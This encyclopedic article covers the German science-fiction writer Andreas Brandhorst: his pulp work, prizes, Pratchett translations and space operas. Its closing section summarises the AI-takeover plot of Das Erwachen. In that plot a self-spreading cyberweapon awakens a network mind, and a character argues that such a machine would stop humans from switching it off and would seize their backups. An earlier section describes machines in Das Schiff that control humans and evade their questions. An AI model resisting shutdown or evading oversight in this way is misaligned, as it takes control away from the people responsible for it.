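# Andreas Brandhorst: science-fiction novelist, translator and author of Das Erwachen

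## Pulp series, early novels and translation

Andreas Brandhorst (born 1956 in Rahden, Germany) is a science-fiction novelist who also translated English-language fiction into German for many years. He matters to the public discussion of AI mainly because of *Das Erwachen* ("The Awakening", 2017), a thriller about a machine mind that arises in the world's computer networks. Thrillers reach many people who will never read a technical paper on AI risk, the possibility that AI systems cause serious harm, up to humanity losing control of its future.

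By the time that book came out, he had been publishing fiction for at least 35 years. He lived in Italy for about thirty years and has since moved back to northern Germany. The German Literature Archive's name record, DLA Marbach's *Brandhorst, Andreas (1956-)*, lists four pseudonyms: Andreas Weiler, Andreas Werning, Thomas Lockwood and Horst Brand, which reverses the two halves of his surname. AbeBooks' short biography, *Andreas Brandhorst*, dates his own writing from the 1990s, after a start as a translator, but he won a national prize for a short story in 1983.

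### Die Terranauten

Some of Brandhorst's early fiction belongs to *Die Terranauten* ("The Terranauts"), a series that the publisher Bastei first issued as Heftromane. A Heftroman (roughly "booklet novel") is a cheap, short German pulp novel sold at newsstands, usually one instalment of a series by several authors. According to Author Wars' *Die Terranauten, #1*, the first issue appeared in 1979, ran to 68 pages and cost DM 1.60. Two pages explained the world of the series, one previewed the next issue, and three carried advertisements. By no. 67, in 1981, the price had risen to DM 1.80 and, according to Author Wars' *Die Terranauten, #67*, advertisements took up six pages.

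The series came out weekly. When no. 10 reached the newsstands in 1980, Bastei also released no. 1185 of the crime series *Jerry Cotton*, no. 86 of the ghost-hunter series *John Sinclair* and several others, according to Author Wars' *Agenten im Weltall*.

A single author would have struggled to keep up that pace, so a team wrote the issues, and Michael Görden and Rolf Schmitz edited them. Thomas R. P. Mielke and Rolf W. Liersch had developed the concept from 1976, three years before the first issue, according to the literary agency AVA international's page *Thomas R. P. Mielke*. A writer who joined such a team received a ready-made world, a fixed length and a deadline. Because of the printed preview, somebody also had to settle the next instalment, at least in outline, before the current one went to press.

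According to BookBeat, an e-book and audiobook service, the series ran to 99 Hefte between 1979 and 1981 and 18 paperbacks between 1981 and 1987. The extract BookBeat uses to advertise one instalment gives an idea of the style. Dark clouds approach from the west, and the narrator, who has a "Multibewusstsein" (multiple consciousness), announces the disaster in a three-word paragraph, "Wir hatten versagt" ("We had failed").

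Two of the paperbacks are certainly Brandhorst's. BookBrainz's *Andreas Brandhorst* lists *Kosmisches Labyrinth* ("Cosmic Labyrinth", 1983). BookBrainz's *Die Terranauten (SF series)* numbers it 105, which would make it the sixth paperback, though other bibliographies number the volumes differently. *Das Terranautenprojekt* ("The Terranaut Project") followed under the name Andreas Weiler in July 1987, the last year of the series. Author Wars' *Das Terranautenprojekt* gives its length as 221 pages, more than three times that of a Heft. His share of the weekly issues is harder to determine, partly because the Apex-Verlag, which now reissues them as e-books, advertises them as the work of a team.

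He went back to shared worlds much later, with two volumes for the long-running German series *Perry Rhodan* in 2004 and 2005.

### A prize story and a dozen novels

"Die Planktonfischer" ("The Plankton Fishers") was sold in a different market from the pulp series. It appeared in 1982 in *Die Träume des Saturn* ("The Dreams of Saturn"), a hardcover anthology from Arena. Author Wars lists the book at DM 22.80, nearly thirteen times the price of a *Terranauten* issue the year before.

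In 1983 the story won the Kurd-Laßwitz-Preis for the best German-language short story. The prize is a leading annual award for science fiction in German, and the science-fiction news site File 770 calls it the best-known in Germany. It dates from 1981 and is named after the early science-fiction author Kurd Laßwitz (1848–1910). It also has a category for translators.

The other main German award, the Deutscher Science-Fiction-Preis, did not yet exist. The Science Fiction Club Deutschland founded it in 1985 for the best German novel and short story of the previous year. Its second novel prize went to Mielke, one of the two inventors of *Die Terranauten*, so pulp work evidently did not prevent a writer from winning prizes.

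"Die Planktonfischer" also travelled. An Italian catalogue of fantastic fiction, under *Andreas Brandhorst*, records a translation by Gabriele Fischer in 1990.

Brandhorst published twelve novels between 1983 and 1991, not counting the *Terranauten* paperbacks. *Der Netzparasit* ("The Net Parasite"), *Schatten des Ichs* ("Shadows of the Self") and, under the name Andreas Werning, *Die Sirenen von Kalypso* ("The Sirens of Kalypso") appeared in 1983. In 1984 he published *Mondsturmzeit* ("Moonstorm Time") and *Verschwörung auf Gilgam* ("Conspiracy on Gilgam"), and wrote *In den Städten, in den Tempeln* ("In the Cities, in the Temples") with Horst Pukallus, also a science-fiction writer and translator. *Das eherne Schwert* ("The Brazen Sword") and *Planet der wandernden Berge* ("Planet of the Wandering Mountains") followed in 1985. All three volumes of the trilogy *Im Zeichen der Feuerstraße*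 ("Under the Sign of the Road of Fire"), *Dürre* ("Drought"), *Flut* ("Flood") and *Eis* ("Ice"), came out in 1988. *Die Macht der Träume* ("The Power of Dreams") followed in 1991.

People who followed science fiction noticed Brandhorst early. Thomas M. Loock interviewed him in 1983 for a reader on German science fiction, catalogued as Author Wars' *Andreas Brandhorst (geb. 1956)*. In 1986 the critic Michael K. Iwoleit published an essay on him in Heyne's science-fiction yearbook. Author Wars' *Andreas Brandhorst* lists the essay as the fourth in a series on German science fiction and its authors.

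After 1991, Brandhorst published no novels of his own until 2004, when he returned with the Kantaki books. These are space opera, adventure science fiction on a galactic scale, with many worlds, species and long histories. Fans disagree about what the term covers. In an issue of the German magazine *Phantast*, Madera, Pohl and colleagues describe one camp that insists on vast empires, a long history and a final struggle of good against evil, and another that is content with a few planets, some spaceships and a bit of Wild West. They report that nearly everyone agrees a space opera needs a sense of wonder and can do without believable technical explanations.

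### Translating Terry Pratchett

Some of his best-documented translations date from before and after that return. Terry Pratchett (1948–2015) was an English author who set forty-one comic fantasy novels on the Discworld, a flat world carried through space by four elephants on a turtle's back. Brandhorst translated *Soul Music* as *Rollende Steine* (Munich, 1996). He also translated the first three novels about the young witch Tiffany Aching: *The Wee Free Men* as *Kleine freie Männer* (2005), *A Hatful of Sky* as *Ein Hut voller Sterne* (2006) and *Wintersmith* as *Der Winterschmied* (2007). Regina Rawlinson translated the last two Tiffany books. BookBrainz's *Revision #96769* also lists Brandhorst as the translator of Pratchett's essay on a Discworld video game.

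Pratchett is very hard to translate because many of his jokes depend on two English words that sound alike, or on one word with two meanings, and the characters then discuss the joke. In *Sense Relationships and Semantic Problems in Literary Translation*, Schröder compared *Soul Music* with its German translation, *Rollende Steine*, to see how much was preserved.

The novel brings rock music to the Discworld, and its hero is a young harpist called Imp y Celyn. The name is Welsh for "bud of the holly", and Pratchett uses a conversation to lead English readers from it to Buddy Holly. Imp tells his bandmates that his family name means "of the holly". Cliff, a troll, thinks "Imp" sounds a bit like "elf", since an imp is also a small supernatural creature. Imp replies that it just means a small shoot, like a bud. Glod, a dwarf, tries out "Bud y Celyn" and then "Buddy".

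Hardly any of this wordplay works in plain German. Holly is *Stechpalme*, a bud is *Knospe*, and "imp" is not a German word. Brandhorst therefore gives the crucial words in both English and German. His Imp explains that the family name means "von Holly" or, if the others prefer, of the *Stechpalme*, and that Imp means "Knospe", or "Bud" in another language. Cliff's remark becomes vaguer, as he says only that the name has something elvish about it. The singer's name is preserved, but the explanation slows the joke and requires Imp to know English for no apparent reason.

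The troll Cliff becomes *Klippe* in German. He chooses his name because it suggests stone, and *Klippe* keeps that meaning, but it is not also an ordinary man's name, as "Cliff" is. Schröder finds the translation odd but necessary, since trolls on the Discworld take their names from rock.

Elsewhere Brandhorst cut a pun that does not work in German. Two guards watch Imp play, and one remarks that he is playing a harp. The other, Nobby, answers "Lyre". The first guard hears "liar" and protests that he is telling the truth, then realises what has happened and accuses Nobby of having waited all his life to make that pun. The German words for lyre and liar, *Leier* and *Lügner*, sound too different to be confused. Brandhorst kept the remark about the harp and the answer "Leier", dropped the protest and the accusation, and went straight to Imp's insistence that the instrument is a harp. Imp still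 joins the conversation, as the plot requires, but the only comedy left is the guards' disagreement about the instrument.

In one Discworld novel, a wizard with no sense of humour has named his raven Quoth, after "Quoth the raven" in Edgar Allan Poe's poem. Brandhorst kept the English name and explained the allusion in a footnote. Schröder thinks this spoils the joke and would have called the bird *Sprach* ("spoke"), because there are well-known German versions of the poem. She is probably right. She also has a better name for the Hogfather, the Discworld's Father Christmas, who rides behind four boars. Brandhorst's *Schneevater* ("Snow Father") keeps the reference to winter but drops the pig, while her *Schweinachtsmann* combines *Schwein* (pig) and *Weihnachtsmann* (Father Christmas).

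Some of her objections are less convincing. Pratchett calls a sulking university dean "a rebel without a pause", after the James Dean film *Rebel Without a Cause*. The film has a quite different title in German, and Brandhorst made the dean a rebel in search of something to rebel against. Schröder infers from this that he understood the allusion but could not translate it. But a few lines earlier the dean has been hoping somebody will ask him what he is rebelling against, so the German line is a new joke that fits the scene.

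Brandhorst's translation of the school dinner is harder to defend. Pratchett's pupils eat "Dead Man's Fingers" and "Eyeball Pudding", which Brandhorst replaced with "Händelkraut" and "Vitaminpudding". Schröder rules out a literal translation because German schools have no tradition of giving food horrible names, but German children would surely have enjoyed an eyeball pudding anyway.

Dialect poses a different difficulty in the Tiffany Aching books. Tiffany's allies, the Nac Mac Feegle, are tiny, thieving, brawling fairies who speak broad Scots. *The Translation of Culture-specific Material in Children's Literature* (Davies 2018), a master's thesis at Leipzig, examines how Brandhorst handled them. He gave the Feegles some colloquial words and the rhythms of spoken German, but they remain easy to understand, and Davies thinks this does not do full justice to the original. The translation loses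 more with the country people around Tiffany. Pratchett marks their speech as rural and poor, but Brandhorst has them speak standard German, which weakens the emotion in their scenes.

He did better with the Feegles' poet. Each clan has a "gonnagle", a bard who uses bad verse as a weapon. The word recalls William McGonagall, a Scottish poet famous for his terrible verse, whom few German readers know. Brandhorst coined *Dudler*, from *Dudelsack* (bagpipe), which drops the poet's name but keeps a Scottish association. He also had to write bad verse in German. Pratchett's gonnagle closes with an event "celebrated in this hasty rhyme"; the German ends "mit diesem hastigen Reim verschallen". *Verschallen* is an old verb for a sound dying away, and it makes little sense here. Brandhorst seems to have chosen it because it rhymes with *allen* in the line before, which is how McGonagall worked. Davies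 also thinks the German captures McGonagall's style.

When the Feegles travel by water, they mangle "Row, row, row your boat". Brandhorst had them mangle "Ein Schiff wird kommen" ("A ship will come") instead, a hit song that older German readers know by heart. This preserves the chaos, but Davies points out that the song doesn't fully fit the scene, because the woman in it stands on the quay waiting for a ship, while the Feegles are already afloat.

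Other pairs show how uneven the results could be. The first three come from Schröder, the rest from Davies.

| Pratchett's English | Brandhorst's German | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "The Whom" (the band The Who) | "Die Wem" | The grammar joke works; the band is gone |
| "Lead Balloon" (Led Zeppelin) | "Bleiballon" | A literal version that hides the band |
| "some felonious monk" (the jazz pianist Thelonious Monk) | a "sinful monk" | The allusion depends on sound and is lost |
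| "There can only be one" (the film *Highlander*) | "Es kann nur eine geben" | Kept: the film's German subtitle, with a feminine ending |
| "Ye'll tak' the high road an' I'll tak' yer wallet" | "Du nimmst die Straße und ich dein Geld" | The robbery stays; the Scottish song goes |

References to films tend to survive translation because German audiences have seen the same films, but Davies finds that subtler verbal allusions mostly disappear. Brandhorst correctly translates nearly every plant and animal name in the thesis's long list, including *Bergahorn* for the British sycamore, though he renders one vole as a *Maulwurf* (mole).

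Davies calls the translations "not uncontroversial" but judges them favourably, taking Pratchett's popularity in German-speaking countries as a sign that they work. This is fairly weak evidence, since readers who never see the English won't notice the missing jokes, and good sales may owe more to Pratchett's stories than to the translations. The line-by-line comparisons are better evidence, and they show that Brandhorst usually put the story first and dropped puns that would have slowed the scene.

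## The space operas from Kantaki to Eternia

Brandhorst returned in 2004 with the first of six novels set in the same universe. The first trilogy consists of *Diamant* ("Diamond", 2004), *Der Metamorph* ("The Metamorph", 2004) and *Der Zeitkrieg* ("The Time War", 2005). The second consists of *Feuervögel* ("Firebirds", 2006), *Feuerstürme* ("Firestorms", 2007) and *Feuerträume* ("Fire Dreams", 2008).

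### The Kantaki

The Kantaki are an insect-like species with a near monopoly on faster-than-light travel. They can also manipulate time, according to the description of *Diamant* on the book site Margins. Humans have settled a large part of the galaxy but mostly need the Kantaki to travel through it. Two economic powers, the Consortium and the Alliance, share control of human space, according to the blurb of Piper's 2017 edition of *Diamant*.

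A few humans have the gift of piloting Kantaki ships. An unsigned online summary, also headed *Diamant*, describes the ships as living things that form a symbiotic bond with their pilots, who from then on live partly outside normal time. The summary is a weak source (it gets a prize wrong, for example), but the whole plot depends on this point, and the claim is consistent with the publisher's description in Nextory's *Rise of Humanity*, in which a pilot can enter realms outside linear time.

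In the year 421 of a new calendar, Rungard Avar Valdorian, the head of the Consortium, is 147 years old and dying. The treatments that kept him young have stopped working, and the Kantaki refuse his request for help. Then he remembers Lidia DiKastro, whom he loved when they were young and who now flies a Kantaki ship under the name Diamant. He is prepared to start a war to find her, even though it could ruin his business empire. Lidia gave up ordinary human ties to see the cosmos and, living outside ordinary time, has kept the youth that Valdorian can no longer buy.

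Valdorian doesn't know that others are using him. Long before the story opens, beings called the Temporals fought a time war that left regions where the usual laws of space and time fail. They ended up in a timeless prison and have been trying to escape ever since. In the second volume, Valdorian travels to the planet Kerberos, where a destructive power from the past sleeps deep underground. An elderly monk there has taken in a boy who can heal himself, and the security forces are hunting the "Metamorph", a synthetic being that escaped from a laboratory, according to Nextory's *The Kantaki Saga*.

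By the third volume, Valdorian has learned that he released a shard of something called the Omnivore while he was the Temporals' slave, according to the publisher's description of *Time War* on Lismio. A second time war breaks out. The first created an endless number of alternative timelines, and the second threatens to extinguish them all. The Kantaki and their allies are losing, and their one hope, according to the description on Fantastic Fiction, is to stop the Temporals at the point where they first interfered with history.

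The second trilogy keeps the universe but moves on to another war, against the Graken, who give the trilogy its name.

Computers play no visible part in the descriptions of the first three books. The Metamorph, an artificial creature that its makers fail to contain, comes closest to AI, but it is described as "synthetic", which could just as well mean grown as programmed. A Swedish listener on Nextory found the first volume of the saga "riktigt tråkig" (really boring).

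### Long lives and older powers

Valdorian's wish for more time recurs in different forms in most of the later books. Corwain, the hero of *Das Kosmotop*, has centuries of experience to draw on. He needs it because the only person who can prove his innocence is stuck aboard the Kosmotop, a ship that takes "samples" of every civilisation it meets and leaves devastation behind.

Older and stronger civilisations are just as common. In *Das Artefakt* ("The Artefact"), humanity is on probation. Six hundred years after a catastrophe, humans want to join the circle of the *Hohe Mächte* ("High Powers"), and an organisation called the Aegis sends development aid to the worlds that suffered. Somebody finds an artefact on Heraklon, a planet reserved for diplomacy, that could provide technology as good as the High Powers' own. The Aegis sends its agent Rahil Tennerit, who has already failed once, to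 investigate. Powerful opponents want to keep humanity out of the circle permanently. The valuable find is also a temptation, because humans could use it to bypass their probation.

*Omni* (2016) shows such a relationship from the inside. Its main character, Aurelius, is a human who has served Omni, a league of ancient civilisations, for thousands of years. Author Wars lists the novel under the series title "Omniversum". *Das Arkonadia-Rätsel* ("The Arkonadia Riddle") is set in the same universe, according to its subtitle.

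Some of the space operas have simpler premises. In *Splitter der Zeit* ("Splinters of Time"), the alien Honta have attacked humanity for centuries and nobody knows why, according to Fischer Verlage's *Sliver of Time*. In 3233 they invade the colony of Harkonia, more than 8,000 light-years from Earth, and kill the mother of seven-year-old Cameron, who grows up to join the military and take revenge. In *Eklipse*, a starship returns to an Earth from which almost everyone has vanished. According to BookBeat, the ship also carries a stowaway, a "Spike", which can infect a planet's biosphere within days.

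### The machines of Das Schiff

*Das Schiff* ("The Ship", 2015) combines long life, a vanished civilisation and deep time in a story where a machine intelligence called the Cluster is in charge. The ancestors of the last humans built the machines that make up the Cluster, and for a thousand years those machines have been sending probes to the stars at the speed of light.

Most of the humans left on Earth are immortal. The exceptions are the few Mindtalkers, who still grow old and die. The machines depend on them because, according to the publisher's description reproduced on Audible's page for *Das Schiff*, only they can send their thoughts across light-years and steer the probes.

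A sample of the novel from the e-lending service Onleihe (2017) shows this dependence from a human's point of view. Adam is a frail old man and one of 131 Mindtalkers. The Cluster deals with him through Bartholomäus, an avatar with a silver face and grey, analytical eyes. Bartholomäus tells Adam that he doesn't want to lose him again, smiles in a way that doesn't suit the face, and promises that the machines will soon send him back to the stars.

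On the way home, Adam realises that Bartholomäus has dodged a question. The avatar was supposedly looking for him, but the machines always know where every Mindtalker is, because each carries something inside that constantly sends them signals. Adam falls asleep without working out why anyone would need to search. It is a good small scene, because the machine is kind to Adam, and he has just caught it in something close to a lie but can do nothing about it.

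The second viewpoint character is Evelyn, who is 419. A treatment on her thirtieth birthday made her immortal and protected her from disease. She has come out on a stormy night to contact Adam. She belongs to a group that keeps finding tricks to outwit the Cluster. One of these is a scrambler, a small device that hides her from the machines' tracking signals, but they can still see her. When the avatar turns up, she crouches in a wood for half an hour, afraid that another will come and ask what she is doing there.

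The machines control movement and information, though they don't seem to keep immortals short of anything. Nobody in the sample threatens the woman, who has lived for four centuries, but she needs smuggled equipment to have a private conversation with an old man.

According to the description of a 2025 e-book edition, *The Ship*, the Cluster aims to found colonies beyond Earth, spread machine consciousness and continue its evolution, and look for other intelligent life. The machines also want the technology of the Muriah, the only advanced civilisation known to have existed in the Milky Way. The Muriah built the "Cascade", a network of tunnels through space-time, and died out before a "world fire" destroyed several other peoples a million years ago. The probes have mostly found ruins, but something between the stars has been listening to their signals for centuries and eventually reaches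 a decision.

The publishers' descriptions present the danger as an ancient enemy that has slept for a million years and is now waking up. The Cluster comes across as much more suspect in the sample. The two accounts are compatible, because the machines' own search attracts the enemy's attention. The Cluster can put humans at risk without wishing them harm, since it is pursuing a dangerous project of its own and the people who would suffer from it have no say. This is a recognisable form of AI risk, and humans have already lost control before the book begins.

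Brandhorst was writing about AI before *Das Erwachen* appeared in 2017. *Das Schiff*, published two years earlier, has a plot based on machine rule. The later thriller moved the subject from the far future to the present-day internet, where many more readers would recognise it.

He has returned to this setting twice. Author Wars' *All die Jahrtausende* records a 2018 story ("All the Millennia") that Piper printed in the paperback of the novel. Author Wars' *Infinitia* places *Infinitia* (Piper, 2024) in the same series.

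### Publishers and prizes

Heyne, part of the Penguin Random House group, was the first publisher of the Kantaki novels and also published *Das Artefakt* and *Das Kosmotop*. Piper then published *Das Schiff*, *Omni*, *Das Erwachen* and *Eklipse*, and also acquired some of the older books. It issued the first e-book of *Diamant* in September 2016, according to Author Wars' *Diamant*, and its own paperback in August 2017. S. Fischer published *Splitter der Zeit*.

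Brandhorst's periods with Heyne and Piper overlap. According to Author Wars, Heyne published the 608-page *Zeta* in February 2024, the same year in which Piper published *Infinitia*. Both houses have published his space operas, so subject matter doesn't explain the division.

His prizes for novels all fall within five years:

| Novel | Kurd-Laßwitz-Preis | Deutscher Science-Fiction-Preis |
|---|---|---|
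| *Diamant* | Nominated | Nominated |
| *Das Artefakt* | – | Won, 2013 |
| *Das Schiff* | Won, 2016 | Won, 2016 |
| *Omni* | Won, 2017 | Shortlisted, 2017 |
| *Das Erwachen* | Nominated, 2018 | – |
| *Ruf der Unendlichkeit* ("Call of Infinity") | – | Tenth place, 2023 |

The unsigned summary of *Diamant* says the book won the Kurd-Laßwitz-Preis, but Author Wars lists only two nominations. File 770 confirms that *Das Schiff* won both the Kurd-Laßwitz-Preis and the Deutscher Science Fiction Preis. *Omni* won the Kurd-Laßwitz-Preis over twelve other novels, including Marc Elsberg's thriller *Helix*, according to Locus' *2017 Kurd Laßwitz Preis Winners* (2017). It was also shortlisted for the Deutscher Science Fiction Preis (File 770, *2017 Deutsche Science Fiction Preis Shortlist*), but Dirk van den Boom won.

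*Das Erwachen*, Brandhorst's best-known novel about AI, won neither the Kurd-Laßwitz-Preis nor the Deutscher Science Fiction Preis. Michael Marrak's *Der Kanon mechanischer Seelen* ("The Canon of Mechanical Souls") won the first, according to Locus' *2018 Kurd Laßwitz Preis* (2018), and Marc-Uwe Kling's *QualityLand* won the second. *Ruf der Unendlichkeit* placed tenth for the Deutscher Science Fiction Preis, according to Locus' *2023 Deutscher Science Fiction Preis Winners* (2023).

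Professional writers, translators, editors, publishers, artists and specialist journalists vote on the Kurd-Laßwitz-Preis, which carries no money. A win therefore reflects a book's standing among the author's colleagues, which may have little to do with sales. No novel by Brandhorst reached the ballot of ten in the 2026 vote, which covered books from 2025 (Kurd Laßwitz Preis, 2026).

### Origin and Eternia

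His eligible book that year was *Origin: Die Entdeckung* ("The Discovery"), the first volume of a Heyne trilogy in which each book has a different author. Joshua Tree wrote the second, *Die Erweckung* ("The Awakening", not to be confused with Brandhorst's own *Das Erwachen*), and Brandon Q. Morris the third, *Die Erlösung* ("The Redemption"). Morris did make the 2026 ballot, in sixth place, but with another novel.

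*Origin* (Brandhorst, 2025) begins on a space station near Neptune. Flora, a researcher, is about to take a capsule so deep into the planet that she will not come back, and her young colleague Sunset is begging her to stay. The station's AI, Infinity, apologises for interrupting and reports that one of its probes has found a structure, still producing energy, on a lump of ice and rock in the Kuiper Belt, beyond Neptune. Flora turns back to look, so the interruption probably saves her life, though nothing suggests that Infinity intended it to.

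Infinity is very different from the Cluster. It answers questions, checks the records for lost spacecraft and labels a guess as speculation before offering it. Ten years after *Das Schiff*, Brandhorst was willing to write an AI as a competent colleague.

The main character is Lea Lehora, who studies extraterrestrial fossils and comes from a floating city on an Earth that is now all ocean. Engineers melting the Martian ice cap show her a smooth wedge that has been in the ice for twenty million years. It resembles two she once found on a moon of Saturn. A bomb then brings the cave down on her. Suspicion has already fallen on an underground movement of the "Wet", as people from Earth are known.

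The finds lead to an expedition. In the second volume, Schweitzer's *Origin*, Lea wakes aboard the starship *Wayfarer* after more than 450 years in cold sleep, near the home world of humanity's extraterrestrial ancestors. The crew had expected a thriving civilisation but finds a ring of ancient artefacts in orbit and a centuries-old signal that turns out to be deadly. In the third volume the ship is gone and the survivors are scattered in escape capsules. A quantum intelligence saves many of them, but its plan differs from theirs. This intelligence is much closer to the Cluster than to Infinity, but Morris wrote this volume, so it isn't evidence of what Brandhorst thinks.

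Götz Piesbergen, in Warp-Core's *Origin* (2026), gave the trilogy's last volume one point out of ten. He thought its first 300 pages superfluous and its soldiers and scientists flat, and complained that it resolves its most interesting mystery, why the first humans left home, far too late. He blamed some of this on what Morris had inherited, above all the feud between the Wet and the Dry. He also called the first two books rather disappointing and rated Tree's slightly above Brandhorst's opening volume.

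Brandhorst went back to working alone for *Eternia*, a 496-page novel that Heyne published on 16 September 2026 as the first of another trilogy. The republic of Eternia unites ten thousand solar systems. The Keepers, a caste of unusually long-lived humans, control it, and an immortal sovereign, Amaya Mo, governs from the central world of Proxima. A ship crashes on the planet Arkturion, and the spider-like Arachnids who live there raise the only survivor, a girl called Sinja. Thirty years later, people across the galaxy revere her as a saint with miraculous powers. The Keepers send one of their own to find out how her powers work and then kill her, according to jpc's *Eternia*.

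Much of this is familiar from the earlier books, but who gets to live long has changed. Valdorian couldn't buy immortality at any price, and in *Das Schiff* nearly everyone has it. In *Eternia* longevity belongs to the people in charge. The blurb doesn't mention machine intelligence. Lukas Jenkner, who reviewed the novel for the *Stuttgarter Zeitung* in October 2026, found it closer to the present than it first appears. That may be partly because its long-lived elite orders the death of a popular saint.

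## Das Erwachen and the risk of AI

*Das Erwachen* describes how an accident might create a superintelligence, a mind much more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task. A researcher in acTVism's *Forscher warnt „Übermenschliche KI würde uns alle töten* (2025) defines the term more strictly, as AI that is better than humans at everything a mind can do. The researcher says that such AI does not exist yet, but that companies are rushing to build it and say so openly.

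Reinhard Heil, introducing an interview with the novelist Karl Olsberg, describes the gravest form of AI risk as AI getting out of control and either threatening the existence of all humanity or severely and lastingly limiting what humanity can become. AI risk also includes the great harm people can do with AI that works exactly as they intended. Brandhorst's novel allows for both dangers, because the trouble starts with a weapon that people built deliberately.

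### Five quotations and a prologue

*Das Erwachen* (Brandhorst, 2017) opens with five quotations. In one, from December 2014, the physicist Stephen Hawking warns that true AI could mean the end of humanity. Steve Wozniak of Apple expects computers to replace slow humans because computers can run companies more efficiently. Clive Sinclair, who invented the ZX home computers, thinks survival will become extremely difficult once we build machines superior to us. In an August 2014 tweet, Elon Musk calls AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

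Sergey Brin of Google is an exception. In November 2002 he talked about HAL, the computer that kills members of a spaceship's crew in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Brin hoped that nobody would ever see such a bug again, but said that Google was aiming for this kind of AI and had already come part of the way.

The quotations are weak evidence. They come from famous people, and only Wozniak gives much of a reason, which is speed. Brin's is the most unsettling of the five because he wanted to build the technology.

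The prologue takes place at a war-bond rally in Virginia in 1943. The army has rejected Jeremy Hampstead because of a bad foot, so he has put all his money into war bonds, including what he and his girlfriend Lucy had saved for their wedding. Lucy keeps bringing up the money, but Jeremy tells her that the Allies need better machines, above all better calculating machines. He gets carried away and imagines one so fast that it begins to think. Such machines would take over the heavy work in the factories and end poverty and war.

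Lucy also asks what would happen if somebody like Hitler had such machines. Jeremy has thought about this, and says they wouldn't obey such a person because they would think too fast and too well. Lucy then asks who controls them in that case.

He has no answer. He assumes that a very intelligent machine would also be good, although a machine that is free to disobey Hitler would be free to disobey Jeremy too. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues against this assumption in *Superintelligence* (2014), which Brandhorst cites a few chapters later. According to Bostrom, almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any goal.

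The story then jumps 88 years, to 2031. Jeremy had predicted that machines would one day be everywhere, like an ocean, and that a single drop would be enough to change everything. The ocean is now the hundred exabytes (a hundred billion gigabytes) that cross the world's networks every day, and the drop is a program of less than one megabyte. It reaches a small server in Watamu, Kenya, through a firewall full of security holes, infects the system files and sends copies of itself to other computers, which do the same. This doesn't require intelligence, since ordinary computer worms have spread in much the same way since the 1980s. Brandhorst doesn't yet reveal who wrote the program, only that the countdown has begun, and the chapters that follow count down from "minus nine".

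### Axel Krohn and Mephisto

Axel Krohn is 31 and runs a small games company in Hamburg as a front. He makes his real money selling hacking tools on the darknet, the hidden part of the internet, under the name AK47. He grew up as Aram Kaynak and as a young man joined the Sword of Justice, a group of Kurdish hackers that sabotaged Turkish institutions. He left when its members stopped caring whether people died. Now he wants to buy an island in Fiji for 26 million dollars and live there in safety.

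One wet night he goes to the old harbour to sell a customer access to the European Central Bank's computers for a million euros. He finds two men shot dead and takes a data stick from one of them. A young woman with a pistol demands the stick, but he knocks the gun out of her hand and she runs off.

The stick contains administrator passwords for LivingMagic, the leading maker of virtual-reality games. Axel logs in and looks around without copying anything, in case an AI is guarding the files. He notices some folders that should take up four terabytes but occupy five and a half. A hidden directory called Mephisto accounts for the difference.

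Mephisto is a plan by the National Security Agency (NSA), an American intelligence service, for a first strike in a global cyberwar. The attackers would shut down the enemy's power and water, jam its communications and crash its stock markets. Axel works out that people in a big city would be stuck in lifts or behind electronic doors and would run out of drinking water within days. The directory also holds the weapons, which are viruses that alter themselves to get into computers and then open them to remote control. The planners want to capture the enemy's weapons and turn them against their owners. Axel suspects that the games are the delivery system, since LivingMagic sells them in Russia and China too.

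This is the cleverest part of the set-up. The NSA has built a program that can adapt to any computer, take it over and connect it to others. Such a program already has much of what a hostile machine mind would need, and lacks only the mind itself.

The infrastructure is failing even before that. In Rome, Viktoria Jorun Dahl, who runs an international institute for peace and security, hears at her morning briefing that saboteurs have attacked the control systems of the hyperloop between Moscow and Ankara. A train was travelling through the vacuum tube at more than 1,000 kilometres an hour when the seals broke, and there are many casualties. Shadow, the even more radical successor to Axel's old group, has claimed responsibility. There have also been faults at the Sizewell nuclear plants in England and in North American air-traffic control, and somebody has planted malicious software in the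 German electricity grid. Viktoria's analysts see only a 52 per cent chance that these are test runs for something much bigger, but she passes the warning on.

According to the blurb on the retailer Galaxus' page for the novel, Axel then accidentally releases the virus and something awakens in the networks. A reviewer's summary in the library catalogue of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology says that the virus joins countless computers into one global network, infrastructure breaks down and governments blame each other. By the time people understand that a new kind of consciousness is growing in the machines, humanity seems doomed. Axel and Giselle, the woman from the harbour, who works for LivingMagic, try to find out what is going on.

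The governments' mistake is easy to believe. They have spent years preparing to attack one another's power stations, so they suspect one another when the stations fail. That suspicion would let a machine go unnoticed with almost no effort to hide.

### Mortimer Swift's warning

The novel's fullest argument about AI comes in a lunch conversation between Viktoria and Mortimer Swift, a courteous New Zealander from the fictional Hawking Foundation. Swift has asked her for an appointment eleven times in five months, and she has given him a whole hour because his foundation is offering her institute an initial ten million euros. She is due to address the United Nations in a month, and he wants her to use the speech to warn the world.

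He starts with a fable. Some sparrows, tired of building nests, decide that an owl could do the hard work for them and set off to find an owl's egg. A bad-tempered, one-eyed sparrow called Scronkfinkle thinks they should first learn how to tame an owl. The leader of the flock replies that a grown owl would be hard to tame, so they should find an egg first and deal with the rest later. Scronkfinkle and a few friends stay behind to work on the problem, with no owl to practise on and no idea how much time they have. A footnote credits the fable to Bostrom, who called it unfinished. When Viktoria asks how it ends, Swift says it has no ending yet, but an untamed owl would grow up and eat the sparrows.

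The fable stands for the control problem, which is how to get a mind more capable than its makers to do what they want. Swift thinks the necessary technology has existed for a long time and that a spark could set it off at any moment. He is worried about a machine with its own consciousness and a broad ability to think, not about industrial robots or talking phones, which he calls merely simulated intelligence. The internet would serve as the machine's nervous system and everything connected to the internet as its hands. It would absorb all human knowledge from the world's databases almost at once, and this "intelligence explosion" would make it a superintelligence. It might be friendly, but if it felt threatened by humans, it would stop them from switching it off, so they have only one chance to get it right.

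Viktoria raises good objections. She points out that critical systems have backups and that somebody can always pull the plug. Swift replies that the machine would take over the backups too, and that by the time things look bad enough for anyone to pull the plug, it will be too late. Viktoria also notes that Musk, whom Swift has just cited, put money into AI companies, and asks whether the warnings could be clever marketing. Instead of answering, Swift compliments her on being well informed and asks how much she knows about AI.

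The weakest step in Swift's argument is the intelligence explosion. Reading every database would give a machine more knowledge, but wouldn't necessarily make it better at thinking. The statistician I. J. Good, who described an intelligence explosion in 1965, proposed a stronger mechanism, in which a machine designs a better machine, which then designs a better one still. Swift's practical advice doesn't depend on this detail. He wants experts worldwide to start work on the control problem before anybody needs the solution, which would be sensible even if the danger arrived slowly.

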